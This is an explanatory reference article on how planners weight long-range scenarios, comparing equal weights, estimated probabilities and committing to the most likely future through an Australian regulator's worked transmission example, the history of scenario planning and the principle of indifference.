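# Equal weights or estimated probabilities for long-range scenarios

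## Three ways to weigh the same four futures

In scenario planning, planners test a long-range plan against several broad descriptions of the future instead of a single forecast. They do this when a decision will outlast any forecast they would trust, as with a power line or a reservoir that will stand for half a century. A plan usually does well in some of those futures and badly in others, so someone has to decide how much each future counts. A planner can count them all equally, estimate how probable each one is, or build for the most likely one.

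How scenarios are weighted can determine which project gets built, as an example from Australia's electricity market shows. A company there that wants to build a large transmission project must generally first compare all the credible ways of meeting the need, some of which may not involve a new line, and identify the one with the greatest net economic benefit. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) explains how to do this in its *Regulatory investment test for transmission application guidelines* (2024). One of the worked examples in the guidelines has three plans, four futures and hypothetical numbers, and is small enough to check by hand. A different plan ranks first under each of the three approaches.

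### Scenarios, weights and expected value

A scenario is a broad description of one way the future could go, and it does not depend on the plan being tested. According to the AER, economic growth, population and the unit cost of power stations belong in the scenario because planners do not expect them to change with the option they choose. A new line may well change which power stations investors build, so the planner works that out separately for each plan in each scenario and counts it among the plan's results. A planner who included it in the scenario instead could end up testing each plan under the conditions that make it look best.

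Averaging across scenarios makes sense only if they form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The four futures in the example combine high or low capital costs with high or low electricity demand. They form a partition if every possible level of cost and demand counts as either high or low, but not both. If the planner instead means two specific values, such as demand growth of exactly 1% and exactly 4%, most possible outcomes match neither, and it is hard to say what the scenarios' probabilities would refer to.

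A weight is the share a scenario receives when the planner averages a plan's results. The weights sum to one. Equal weighting gives each of K scenarios the weight 1/K, which is 25% when there are four. Its usual defence is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when no reason favours one over another. The AER accepts a version of this: a company with no evidence or rationale for putting one scenario above another may weight them all equally. The network companies' own association is firmer. Its guide for practitioners, Energy Networks Australia's *RIT-T Economic Assessment Handbook* (2025), makes equal weights the thing a company *should* use in that position. (RIT-T is the abbreviation for the regulatory investment test.)

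A scenario's weight can differ from its probability. The AER's separate *Cost benefit analysis guidelines* (2024), which cover the national transmission plan, include an example in which a fast-growth future has a likelihood of 35% and a weight of 60%. The planner gives it extra weight because one of the plans would lose money in that future and the planner wants protection against the loss. The 60% reflects how much risk people are willing to bear, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast.

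When the weights are probabilities, the weighted average is the plan's expected value. Write B₁ to B₄ for a plan's benefit in each of four scenarios, w₁ to w₄ for the weights, and C for its expected cost. Then

expected net value = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + w₃B₃ + w₄B₄ − C.

A planner can't judge from the formula whether the probabilities are any good. One test is calibration, which compares probabilities with frequencies. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), took rain forecasts as the model case. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days that got a 30% forecast. This is a modest standard. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would meet it without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Testing calibration also requires a long series of forecasts, while a set of scenarios for one investment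 resolves once, perhaps decades later. If a future rated at 45% never arrives, the 45% may still have been sound.

Committing to the best estimate means choosing the plan that does best in the single most probable scenario. In the formula, that scenario gets a weight of one and all the others get zero. A hedge is a plan that gives up some gain in the favoured scenario to do better in others. Even the most probable scenario can have less than a 50% chance of occurring. In November 2025 the Australian Energy Market Operator, which draws up the national plan, published new weights for its three scenarios, and the leading one, Step Change, got 46% (AEMO, 2025).

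### The regulator's example

The company in the example can choose a network option, a generation option or a demand-side option that would change how much electricity customers use or when they use it. The AER gives each option's benefit in each scenario, measured against a base case in which the company does none of the three.

Costs are calculated separately because steel prices, exchange rates and similar factors can raise or lower them in any scenario. The network option has a 15% chance of costing $22.5m, a 55% chance of costing $25m and a 30% chance of costing $32.5m, for a weighted average of $26.9m. The same method gives $27.4m for the generation option and $5.9m for the demand-side option.

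| $m | Network | Generation | Demand-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: high capital costs, high demand (10%) | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Benefit: high capital costs, low demand (25%) | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Benefit: low capital costs, high demand (45%) | 45 | 40 | 6 |
| Benefit: low capital costs, low demand (20%) | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| Expected cost | 26.9 | 27.4 | 5.9 |
| Net value, stated probabilities | −0.6 | **1.1** | 0.8 |
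| Net value, equal weights | −5.65 | −2.15 | **2.1** |
| Net value, 45% scenario only | **18.1** | 12.6 | 0.1 |

The AER calculates only the row for the stated probabilities. This reference calculates the equal-weight and commitment results from the same figures.

With the stated probabilities, the generation option's benefits total $2.5m + $4m + $18m + $4m = $28.5m, or $1.1m after costs. The demand-side option nets $0.8m, and the network option loses $0.6m. The company should therefore build generation, which leads by $0.3m, about 1% of its cost.

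Equal weights put the demand-side option first at $2.1m, while the network and generation options now do worse than building nothing. The scenario with high capital costs and low demand already had 25%, so the whole reversal comes from moving 20 points out of the low-cost, high-demand scenario, with 15 going to high costs with high demand and 5 to low costs with low demand. Both expensive plans earn most of their benefit in the low-cost, high-demand scenario. Cutting its weight from 45% to 25% lowers the expected benefit by $9m for the network option and $8m for generation, and the extra weight on the other two scenarios adds back only $3.95m for the network option and $4.75m for generation.

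A planner who considers only the most likely scenario, at 45%, builds the network option, which is $5.5m better than generation there at average costs. The network option also leads in that scenario if all three plans come in at their low costs, or all at their high costs. But when all four scenarios are weighted by the same probabilities, it has the lowest expected value of the three plans, and the only negative one.

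Comparing the plans one scenario at a time shows where the disagreement comes from. After costs, the demand-side option is best in every scenario except the favoured one, where the network option is best. (With low costs and low demand, all three lose money and the demand-side option loses the least.) Generation is never best, so a shortlist of each scenario's best plan would leave it out, even though it has the highest expected value.

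Generation has a higher expected value than the network option because it works as a hedge. It does $5.5m worse than the network option in the favoured scenario and $2.5m, $10.5m and $6.5m better in the other three. Weighted by the stated probabilities, that is a loss of about $2.5m against a gain of about $4.2m. The demand-side option is a much stronger hedge. It gives up $18m in the favoured scenario but loses money in only one future, which has a probability of 20%, while generation loses money in three futures with a combined probability of 55%. Ranking by expected value ignores that difference, and a company that cared about it could reasonably prefer the demand-side option without disputing any of the probabilities.

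The three methods also pick different options in the example in the AER's guidelines for the national plan, which has three packages of transmission projects and three scenarios. Package 1 has net benefits of −20, 180 and 125 ($m) under slow, moderate and fast growth; package 2 has 80, 220 and −20; package 3 has 220, 195 and −50. At likelihoods of 15%, 50% and 35%, package 1 comes first with an expected value of $130.8m. Equal weights put package 3 first at $121.7m. A planner who commits to moderate growth picks package 2. (Here too, the equal-weight and commitment results are this reference's own arithmetic.) Committing does less harm this time because package 2 still has the second-highest expected value, $115m. Both tables are teaching examples with invented numbers, so they cannot show how often the methods disagree on real projects, but they do show that the disagreement doesn't require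 unusual conditions.

Australian practice partly combines the three approaches. In the national plan, the package that AEMO finally selects must have a positive net benefit in the most likely scenario, and the AER applies that condition even when AEMO weights all the scenarios equally. The AER's *Review report* (2026) on the latest draft plan repeats the requirement. This is a partial commitment to the most likely scenario, because a package that fails there is rejected, but the package that does best there is not automatically chosen. The four-scenario example does not impose this condition, but all three plans would meet it, the demand-side option by $0.1m.

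### What the example leaves open

The AER simply assumes the 45%, but a real company needs a source for its weights. If it uses the scenarios in the national plan, it must also use the plan's weights. AEMO began setting its latest weights at a full-day workshop in September 2025, described in its *2025-26 Inputs, Assumptions and Scenarios* (2025). Twenty-five representatives of the energy sector used anonymous votes and discussion to judge the relative likelihood of 18 parameters behind the scenarios, and AEMO combined their judgements with its own view of how much each parameter mattered. This process is much more careful than guessing, but it does not establish that futures rated at 46% happen 46% of the time. Energy Networks Australia tells companies to refine their weights with evidence whenever the result is sensitive to them, as it is here, where a $0.3m margin disappears under equal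 weights. It is less clear whether such evidence exists for conditions decades away.

The equal weights also depend on how the futures were divided. Each future gets 25% only because two levels of cost were crossed with two levels of demand, and splitting any one future in two would have reduced every share to 20%. Under the stated probabilities, low capital costs and high demand tend to occur together. High demand has a 69% chance if capital costs turn out low (45 out of 65) and a 29% chance if they turn out high (10 out of 35). Equal weights make it 50% in both cases, which implies that costs and demand are independent, an assumption the planner may not have intended to make.

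Generation, the middle plan, ranks first under the stated probabilities because it performs tolerably in the futures that hurt the network option and still captures most of the gain in the favoured one. Under equal weights, this $27.4m plan loses money on average, and the company would do better not to invest in it. Its regret, meaning its shortfall against the best plan within a single scenario, reaches $13.5m when capital costs are high and demand is low. Whether generation is a sensible compromise or an expensive one depends mostly on how far the true probability of the low-cost, high-demand future exceeds 25%.

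## Deciding whether scenarios should carry weights at all

The regulator's example gives every future a weight from the start, which many scenario planners would object to. The best-known corporate users of scenarios refused to assign probabilities, and official bodies still publish scenarios without probabilities. Whether scenarios should have weights depends on what the planner wants to use them for.

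### How the dispute began

Scenario planning began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces it to Herman Kahn, who wrote out sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn wanted to convince the US Air Force that different sequences could end in many ways, some desirable and some not. He did not need probabilities for this because a set of stories could show the range of outcomes without them.

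Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, two corporate planners who had approached Kahn, took the idea into business. They changed scenarios from the paths Kahn had described to end states, whatever the steps that led there. Wilson's team drew up four futures for the American consumer market by 1980 and gave them probabilities by judgement. Wack's team drew up two futures for international oil to the year 2000 without probabilities. Wack thought that corporate planners already relied too heavily on financial and statistical forecasts, and a scenario with a probability looked like another forecast. Wilson later joined the consulting group at SRI International and gave up probabilities too. In 1988 Peter Schwartz, who had learned the method at SRI and Shell, co-founded the Global Business Network. Most later practitioners learned to leave probabilities out from his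 book *The Art of the Long View*.

*Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2017) reports a more practical reason not to assign probabilities, given by Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist of Shell. When scenarios had probabilities, participants focused on the numbers and then lost interest in examining futures they thought improbable, including some that could do great damage.

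### Probabilities from judged links

The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, instead adopted cross-impact analysis, a method that two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND had devised. A team using Battelle's version chooses up to 24 factors, lists two to four possible states for each in the target year, and gives every state a starting probability. Experts then judge how far each state would raise or lower the chance of the others. The software uses those judgements to move each probability to one (the state occurs) or zero (it doesn't), producing a complete combination of states. It then groups the combinations and ranks them by how often they come up. Even with two states each, 24 factors have about 16.8 million combinations, far too many to judge one at a time.

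The Australian example shows how much the links can matter. In it, low capital costs have a stated probability of 65% and high demand has one of 55%. If costs and demand were independent, the future with both would have a probability of 0.65 × 0.55, or about 36%, instead of 45%. The regulator does not run this variant, but reweighting all four futures in the same way puts the demand-side option first at $1.2m and cuts generation to $0.1m. Two teams could therefore agree on the probabilities for costs and for demand but still recommend different projects because they disagreed about the link.

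However, the software can't improve on the judgements that go into it. A ranking by frequency shows only how often the software produced each result, which is no evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

### Millett's arguments on both sides

Millett joined Battelle in 1979, managed a rewrite of its scenario software and carried out at least 100 projects with it. This work gave him a lot of experience, but also a commercial interest in one side of the dispute.

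The two camps disagree most directly about how probabilities affect managers' attention. Opponents of probabilities want managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely and plan for each one, since the least likely future may hold the biggest threat or opportunity. Millett replies that managers don't treat scenarios equally. They favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and its wishful thinking, and probabilities force them to consider futures that are likely but unwelcome. Jefferson, by contrast, had seen people disregard improbable futures once probabilities were attached. His account and Millett's are both recollections from practice, and both could be accurate about different firms.

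Opponents also complain that a probability implies more precision than anyone has and distracts from the scenario's story. Millett replies that people who must give a probability have to explain it, which exposes their hidden assumptions to colleagues' criticism. Millett's argument seems better, because a planner who worries about false precision can state a range. The complaint that forecasts capture trends but miss sudden breaks is weaker here, because planners need not derive probabilities from trends, and Millett's rest partly on imagination and expert judgement.

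Opponents of weights report that teams can usually agree on a set of plausible scenarios but rarely on their probabilities, and that the argument can spoil the cooperation the exercise was supposed to build. Millett has no real answer to this objection. The damage to teamwork matters, but in the regulator's example a disagreement over one probability could also change which project the company builds, so someone would have to face it eventually.

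Millett concludes that planners should use probabilities when they have the time and budget, the team is comfortable with estimates that change as information arrives, and the managers and company culture favour numbers. These conditions address whether an organisation will tolerate probabilities, but not whether its decision requires them. A company whose managers dislike numbers may still have to choose between a $27m project and a $6m one.

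### Three meanings of "equally likely"

Much of the confusion comes from the instruction to treat all scenarios as equally likely, which can mean at least three things.

Equal weighting can mean giving each scenario equal attention. A team might spend as long on a future with a 10% chance as on one with a 45% chance, because the less likely one is less familiar or more dangerous. Airlines train pilots for engine failure even though it is rare. Wack's followers mostly need this kind of equal weighting, which places no restriction on the probabilities.

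It can also be advice to build the scenarios so that none is much more probable than the rest. Wright and Goodwin point out in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that a detailed story combines many particular outcomes, so its chance of coming true exactly as written is infinitesimal. Four such stories are all very improbable, but a one-in-a-thousand story is still a thousand times as probable as a one-in-a-million story. Even if all four had the same probability, say 2% each, they would cover 8% of what might happen, and an average across them would ignore the other 92%.

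Equal weighting can also mean believing that exactly one of the K scenarios will occur and that each has probability 1/K. Only under this belief is a plain average of the benefits an expected value, because the expected-value formula multiplies each benefit by its probability. Neither hours of discussion nor an intention to make the scenarios comparable can replace that probability.

*The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal* (Rohr and Batley, 2026), a review for the UK Department for Transport, describes how modellers chose 12 scenarios for a national assessment of infrastructure needs to 2050. The modellers wanted diverse, plausible and relevant futures, and they removed both the very extreme and the very central ones. They also stressed that they considered no scenario more likely than any other. An analyst could easily misread this as permission to weight each at one-twelfth.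 The resulting average would describe the modellers' selection better than it described the future, because they had picked the set for its spread and deliberately thinned out the middle.

### When the list is incomplete

The most serious objection to weights applies even to a careful planner with good evidence. Probabilities must sum to one, so assigning them to scenarios assumes that the list of scenarios covers every possible outcome. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2023), in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, give this as Shell's reason for avoiding probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. They argue that over long horizons, some possibilities can't be listed because nobody has imagined them.

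Derbyshire takes the next step of the argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. If a team has spread its probabilities over three outcomes and then thinks of a fourth, it must take probability away from the original three, although it has learned nothing that counts against them. Subjective probabilities, which don't require a record of frequencies, have the same problem because they must also sum to one.

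One reply is to add a catch-all scenario for everything else. If the company in the regulator's example gave it 10% and scaled the other futures down in proportion, the leading one would fall from 45% to 40.5%. The company could then take a new future with a 4% chance out of the catch-all without changing the 40.5%. Shackle rejected this move, arguing that a planner who adds a catch-all is merely admitting to having no grounds for thinking the list complete, and that the older probabilities would still need adjusting when something emerged from it. The second point looks too strong, since the older probabilities can stay the same as long as the new future's probability is no larger than the catch-all's.

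The first point is more serious, because nobody can calculate what a plan would earn in a future that nobody has described. Generation leads the demand-side option by only $0.3m. If both plans were worthless in the unlisted future, generation would lose its full $27.4m and the demand-side option its full $5.9m. A catch-all weight of 1.4% would then reverse the ranking.

The planner can instead make the probabilities conditional on the list. The 45% then means "45% if one of these four futures happens", and thinking of a fifth doesn't change it. The planner can then conclude only that generation has the highest expected value if one of the four happens. For many investments that is good enough, as long as the planner states the condition and asks separately which plan would lose the most if none of the four happened.

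Neither reply defends equal weights any more than it defends estimated probabilities. Equal weights also sum to one, so adding a newly imagined future shrinks them too. Anyone who finds the objection decisive should therefore stop averaging altogether rather than fall back on weights of 1/K.

Derbyshire and colleagues also object that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. They borrow an example in which Miss Julie considers bets on three tennis matches. In one, she knows both players well and expects a very close match. In another, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she has heard that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the match whose players they knew.

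John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity evidential weight, which is unrelated to a scenario's weight in an average. Derbyshire and colleagues interpret it as the completeness of the relevant evidence. They would frame a set of scenarios around the two uncertain factors with the least complete evidence, so that managers have to think about what they know least. This is a sensible way to build scenarios, but it gives no way to combine a plan's results across them. Keynes found it "highly perplexing" whether someone facing two equal probabilities should prefer the one based on more evidence.

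### Plausibility without probability

Many planners who reject probability ask instead whether a future is plausible. Shackle turned this question into a scale on which a decision-maker rates how surprised she would be if an outcome occurred, from not at all to completely astonished. Any number of outcomes can score zero, and adding another doesn't change the existing scores, so the list never has to be complete. For the same reason, the scores can't serve as weights. Even if all four of the regulator's futures seemed perfectly possible, the company would still not know how to combine a $45m benefit in one with a $5m benefit in another. Shackle compared each plan's most striking gain with its most striking loss, which is one of several kinds of decision rule that need no weights.

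Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, surveyed the history of both terms and concluded that scenario planners had wrongly treated them as an either/or choice. In Derbyshire's summary, they connect the choice to three cultural clashes: between quantitative and qualitative work, between people who want to approximate prediction and those who think it impossible, and between people who see scenario planning as a science and those who see it as an art. Derbyshire thinks that Shackle's arguments settle the matter in favour of plausibility. Ramírez and Selin's wish for richer combinations of the two seems easier to defend. A planner could use plausibility to choose which futures to study, and estimate probabilities later if there are plans to compare.

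Some recent official scenarios have no probabilities attached. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress in artificial intelligence stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible, find too little evidence to discount any, and assign no probabilities because the uncertainty is so great. Climate researchers also long published emissions scenarios without probabilities.

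Britain's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), likewise puts likelihoods outside the scope of its five AI scenarios. It intends them for testing policies, and warns that they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. Weighting each at 20% would therefore mean averaging over futures that can partly come true together. The OECD's four scenarios come closer to covering all the possibilities without overlapping, and a reader could reasonably try to estimate their probabilities, but nothing in the paper supports 25% each.

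### Whether scenario work improves decisions

Leaving out probabilities would be easier to justify if scenario work reliably led to better decisions without them. Its most famous success is Shell's. Derbyshire writes that scenarios helped the company anticipate the oil crises of the 1970s and reduce capacity, which gave it an advantage over its rivals. But the two case studies that people still cite for this are by Wack, who led the work, and we can't tell from one company's success what it would have done without scenarios.

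Experiments offer better comparisons. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a laboratory study in which players had to change strategy over several rounds of a simulation to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on their earlier performance. Both results are encouraging, but decisions made in a classroom or a simulation differ greatly from decisions about an investment that will last fifty years.

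*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments on experts, which came closer to real planning. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) describes workshops on transport infrastructure with four scenarios, which the participating companies and agencies intended to use in their own long-range plans. Two to six days before the workshop, without having seen any scenario, each participant judged whether to invest in each of several infrastructure elements.

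Phadnis and colleagues found that using multiple scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall, contrary to earlier findings. But the experts became more favourable to an investment when it proved useful in a scenario they had worked with, and less favourable when it did not. According to the publisher's summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, their choices often changed dramatically and tended to become more flexible.

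The experts' shifts suggest that scenarios can influence a decision in proportion to the attention they get, even when nobody has given them a probability. Leaving out probabilities therefore doesn't make a team's judgement neutral between futures. In the regulator's example, an expert who worked only with low costs and high demand might well become more favourable to the network option, which loses money on average. Wright and Goodwin describe the related risk that imagining a chain of causes and effects makes the whole chain seem more likely than it is. They suggest that working through several different chains may reduce the effect.

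Evidence from actual decisions is much thinner. Rohr and Batley assembled 117 papers and reports from academic databases, an AI search tool, 17 experts and Britain's transport department, and shortlisted the 22 that both of them rated at least moderately relevant. They found none that showed how scenario analysis had affected decisions. Their search covered transport modelling and appraisal, so it was unlikely to find laboratory studies of managers. Still, transport planners use scenarios for expensive, long-lived projects, and Rohr and Batley recommended a formal evaluation of the scenarios the department already uses. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, had also noted how little research tested the effects of scenarios and forecasts. The most helpful experiment here would give two groups the same scenarios but give only one group probabilities.

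### When the decision needs weights

Without that evidence, the planner has to decide based on how the results will be used. Adding results across scenarios requires weights, and if none are stated, each of the K scenarios usually gets 1/K by default. Dividing a budget between preparations for different futures also requires weights. A department can use the British AI scenarios to learn, without any probabilities, that a retraining programme would fail if job losses were widespread. But to decide how much money to move from cyber defence to retraining, it needs some view of how likely widespread job losses are and an estimate of what the money would achieve in each area.

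A team doesn't need weights yet if it is using scenarios only to widen its search for plans. While it looks for weaknesses, invents new options or chooses warning signs to watch, it can spend as much time as it likes on an improbable future. It should be careful about discarding plans at this stage, though, because a hedge like the regulator's generation option can be worth keeping even if it isn't the best plan in any scenario. Weights are also unnecessary when one plan beats every alternative in every scenario, because no weights could change which plan ranks first. The demand-side option is best in only three of the four futures, so the company still has to decide how much the fourth counts.

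## Dividing the future into scenarios

A company with no idea how likely its four scenarios are may want to give each a probability of one quarter. The argument for doing so and the main objection to it are both much older than scenario planning. The objection is that someone else could have divided the same future into three or five scenarios.

### The case for equal probabilities

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined an event's probability as the number of cases that favour it divided by the number of possible cases. This works only if the cases are equally possible. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, Laplace called cases equally possible when we are equally undecided about whether they will happen. The six faces of a die fit that description, and four futures the planner knows nothing about seem at first to fit it too.

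In a later chapter of the same essay (English translation, 1902), Laplace corrects a mistake that scenario planners can easily repeat. The mathematician d'Alembert had calculated the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least once in two tosses. He counted three cases: heads on the first toss, which settles the matter; tails and then heads; and tails twice. Two of the three include heads, so he got 2/3. His cases cover every outcome without overlapping, but he was wrong to give them equal weights. Heads on the first toss has a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each, so the right answer is 3/4.

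When cases were not equally possible, Laplace divided the more probable ones until they were. This is easy with a coin, but he also applied the method where it is much less clear what to count. He assumed that an unknown probability was equally likely to take any value between zero and one, and from five thousand years of sunrises he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why it rises.

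Keynes gave the principle of indifference its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The principle is appealing because unequal weights need a reason. A planner who gave one future 40% without any evidence could not explain why she had favored it over the others.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, defends equal probabilities on the more practical ground that they keep the worst-case expected loss as small as possible. Suppose a planner loses more the less probability she gave to the future that occurs. With weights of 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, her worst case is that the 10% future occurs. She can reduce that loss by shifting weight to that future from the others until all four have 25%, after which raising one would push another below 25%. This is a good argument for caution, but it takes the division into four futures as given, and with five the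 safest weight for each would be 20%.

### Why the list matters

Keynes thought that the principle of indifference led to contradictions unless restricted. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, so "red" gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" also get 1/2 each, so the probabilities of three mutually exclusive colours add up to 1.5.

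Keynes's example about countries is closer to scenario planning. If we know nothing about the size or population of any country, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He should therefore be twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we compare the British Isles with France directly, the two are equally likely. Keynes did not think that treating the number of names as evidence resolved this contradiction, because the names of a region's parts don't tell us how many people live there. Similarly, writing three scenarios about high demand and one about low demand gives a team no evidence about demand.

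Partition dependence is a change in probabilities or decisions that comes only from how someone divided the future into scenarios. It also appears in experiments where people estimate the probabilities themselves, but a planner who uses equal weights can't avoid it, because the weights depend only on the number of scenarios.

The problem gets worse with quantities that vary continuously, since these have no natural units to count. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circumference. It is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle.

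*Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* by the philosopher van Fraassen (1989), gives a simpler version. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm depends on which measurement is assumed to be evenly distributed. If it is edge length, the probability is 1/2, because 1 cm is half of the maximum. If it is the area of a face, the probability is 1/4 (1 cm² out of 4 cm²), and if it is volume, the probability is 1/8 (1 cm³ out of 8 cm³).

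Planners must choose a scale whenever they draw a line between "low" and "high". Suppose electricity demand could grow by anything from 0% to 4% a year for 30 years. If all growth rates are equally likely, growth below 2% has a probability of 50%. But after 30 years, demand would be between 1 and 3.24 times today's level, and growth of 2% a year would bring it to 1.81 times. If all final levels in that range are equally likely, growth below 2% has a probability of only 36%. Planners use both scales, and a planner who knows nothing about demand has no reason to prefer either.

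Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of its parts, but the probability of an outcome must equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts. If that is right, a planner who knows nothing should not calculate expected values. Most companies know something about future demand, though, so this is a better argument against calling equal weights "neutral" than against using weights in general.

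### Jaynes's reply, and when it helps a planner

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Jaynes (1973) argued that people had abandoned the principle of indifference too quickly. He agreed that it was dangerous to declare events equally likely by intuition, and proposed being indifferent between problems instead. Under his rule, if two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we must give them the same answer.

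Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or position. Jaynes argued that a definite answer, if there is one, must therefore stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves slightly. He showed that only 1/2 meets this condition. The answer 1/3 fails because chords with evenly spread endpoints on one circle would not have evenly spread endpoints on a smaller circle inside it. The answer 1/4 fails because midpoints spread evenly over one circle would not be spread evenly over a circle slightly to one side. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a 5-inch circle drawn on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

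Drory (2015) disputes this reply, arguing that the same three symmetries (rotation, size and position) can produce any of the classical answers, because how they apply depends on how the chord is selected. Other writers have suggested replacing indifference with the maximum entropy principle, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution consistent with what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, find that this works no better on the chord problem.

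Van Fraassen shows where the symmetry approach works and where it fails. If a quantity can't be negative and its units are arbitrary, symmetry requires equal probabilities for equal ratios, so the range from 1 to 10 is as probable as the range from 10 to 100. This rule resolves the cube factory problem as long as the range excludes zero. If edges lie between 1 cm and 3 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 2 cm is 63%, whether we calculate it with lengths or areas.

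The same rule fails for a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. It gives a 27% chance that at least half the mixture is water when applied to the water's share of the total, but 50% when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes admitted that he didn't see how to apply his method unambiguously to problems like this. An energy planner would face the same conflict when applying the rule to renewable power's share of generation and to its ratio to fossil power, both ordinary ways to describe the future.

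A planning problem has the symmetry that equal weights require if the planner could swap the names of any two scenarios and everything relevant she knows would still be true. Suppose a company has twelve transformers of the same model, age and load, and wants to know which will fail first. Swapping two serial numbers changes nothing relevant, so each transformer should get 1/12. The same goes for the location of the next fault along a power line, if every kilometre has the same equipment and exposure to storms. In both cases, the planner can assign equal weights because she knows a good deal about the equipment.

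High and low capital costs fail this test. The company knows what power stations cost today and how that cost has changed, and those facts would not stay true if "high" and "low" were swapped. Today's cost also gives the problem a fixed scale, so the argument from arbitrary units doesn't apply. Jaynes could expect real straws to match his prediction because nobody tosses straws skilfully enough to favour one circle over its neighbour, but nothing comparable makes high and low capital costs come up equally often.

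### Splitting one of the regulator's futures

The regulator's example shows how much money can depend on the division. Take the future with low capital costs and high demand, and split it into n variants that differ in some way that has no effect on any plan's benefits, such as which party is in government. Then give all the scenarios equal weights. There are now n + 3 scenarios, and the expected net values in $m are:

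- network: (40 + 45n) / (n + 3) − 26.9
- generation: (61 + 40n) / (n + 3) − 27.4
- demand-side: (26 + 6n) / (n + 3) − 5.9

The figures 40, 61 and 26 are each plan's total benefits across the three futures that are not subdivided. With n = 3, for example, generation's benefits total 61 + 120 = 181 over six scenarios, which averages $30.17m, or $2.77m after costs.

| Variants (n) | Combined weight of the split future | Network | Generation | Demand-side |
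|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −5.65 | −2.15 | **2.10** |
| 2 | 40% | −0.90 | 0.80 | **1.70** |
| 3 | 50% | 2.27 | **2.77** | 1.43 |
| 4 | 57% | **4.53** | 4.17 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 62.5% | **6.23** | 5.23 | 1.10 |

The demand-side option ranks first with one or two variants, generation with three, and the network option with four or more. The information about costs and demand is the same in every row. As n grows, the results approach $18.1m, $12.6m and $0.1m, the values for a company that commits to this future alone. A team that kept adding variants of its favourite future could therefore end up committing to it while claiming to treat all its scenarios equally.

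Few teams would do this on purpose, but ordinary good practice can have a similar effect. The AER advises companies to start from a central scenario, change one assumption at a time, and add scenarios for the assumptions that change which plan ranks first. In its illustration, a new transmission line is worth $15m in the central scenario and a local generator is worth $10m. Faster growth in demand raises these values to $25m and $20m, so the ranking stays the same and the company may not need extra demand scenarios. Lower generation costs change the values to $10m and $20m, which reverses the ranking, so the company may need extra scenarios for generation costs.

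This is a sensible way to find out what matters, but it makes equal weights hard to defend. Suppose the company adds only the low-cost scenario and gives it and the central scenario 50% each. The generator then comes out ahead, $15m to $12.5m. If the company also kept the high-demand scenario and weighted all three equally, the two plans would tie at $16.7m. The AER does not weight these scenarios itself, but a company that combined this advice with equal weights would give the low-cost scenario half the total weight because it changed the ranking, which is no evidence that the scenario is likely.

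### How to divide so that equal weights are right

Keynes tried to repair the principle of indifference by adding two conditions. The relevant evidence must bear on each alternative in the same way, and neither alternative may be one we know how to split into smaller alternatives of the same kind.

Meeting the evidence condition takes judgement. When someone draws balls from an urn by hand, we assume that colour doesn't affect which ball is drawn, but it matters a great deal if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person uses a magnet. A planner who says she has "no evidence" that one future is more likely than another has likewise judged that all the differences she knows about are irrelevant.

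The condition about splitting rules out treating the British Isles as a single alternative, because they contain two countries. It also rules out ranges of a continuous quantity, because every range contains smaller ranges. High demand can always be divided into fairly high and very high, so Keynes's version of the principle doesn't justify assigning 25% to each of the regulator's futures.

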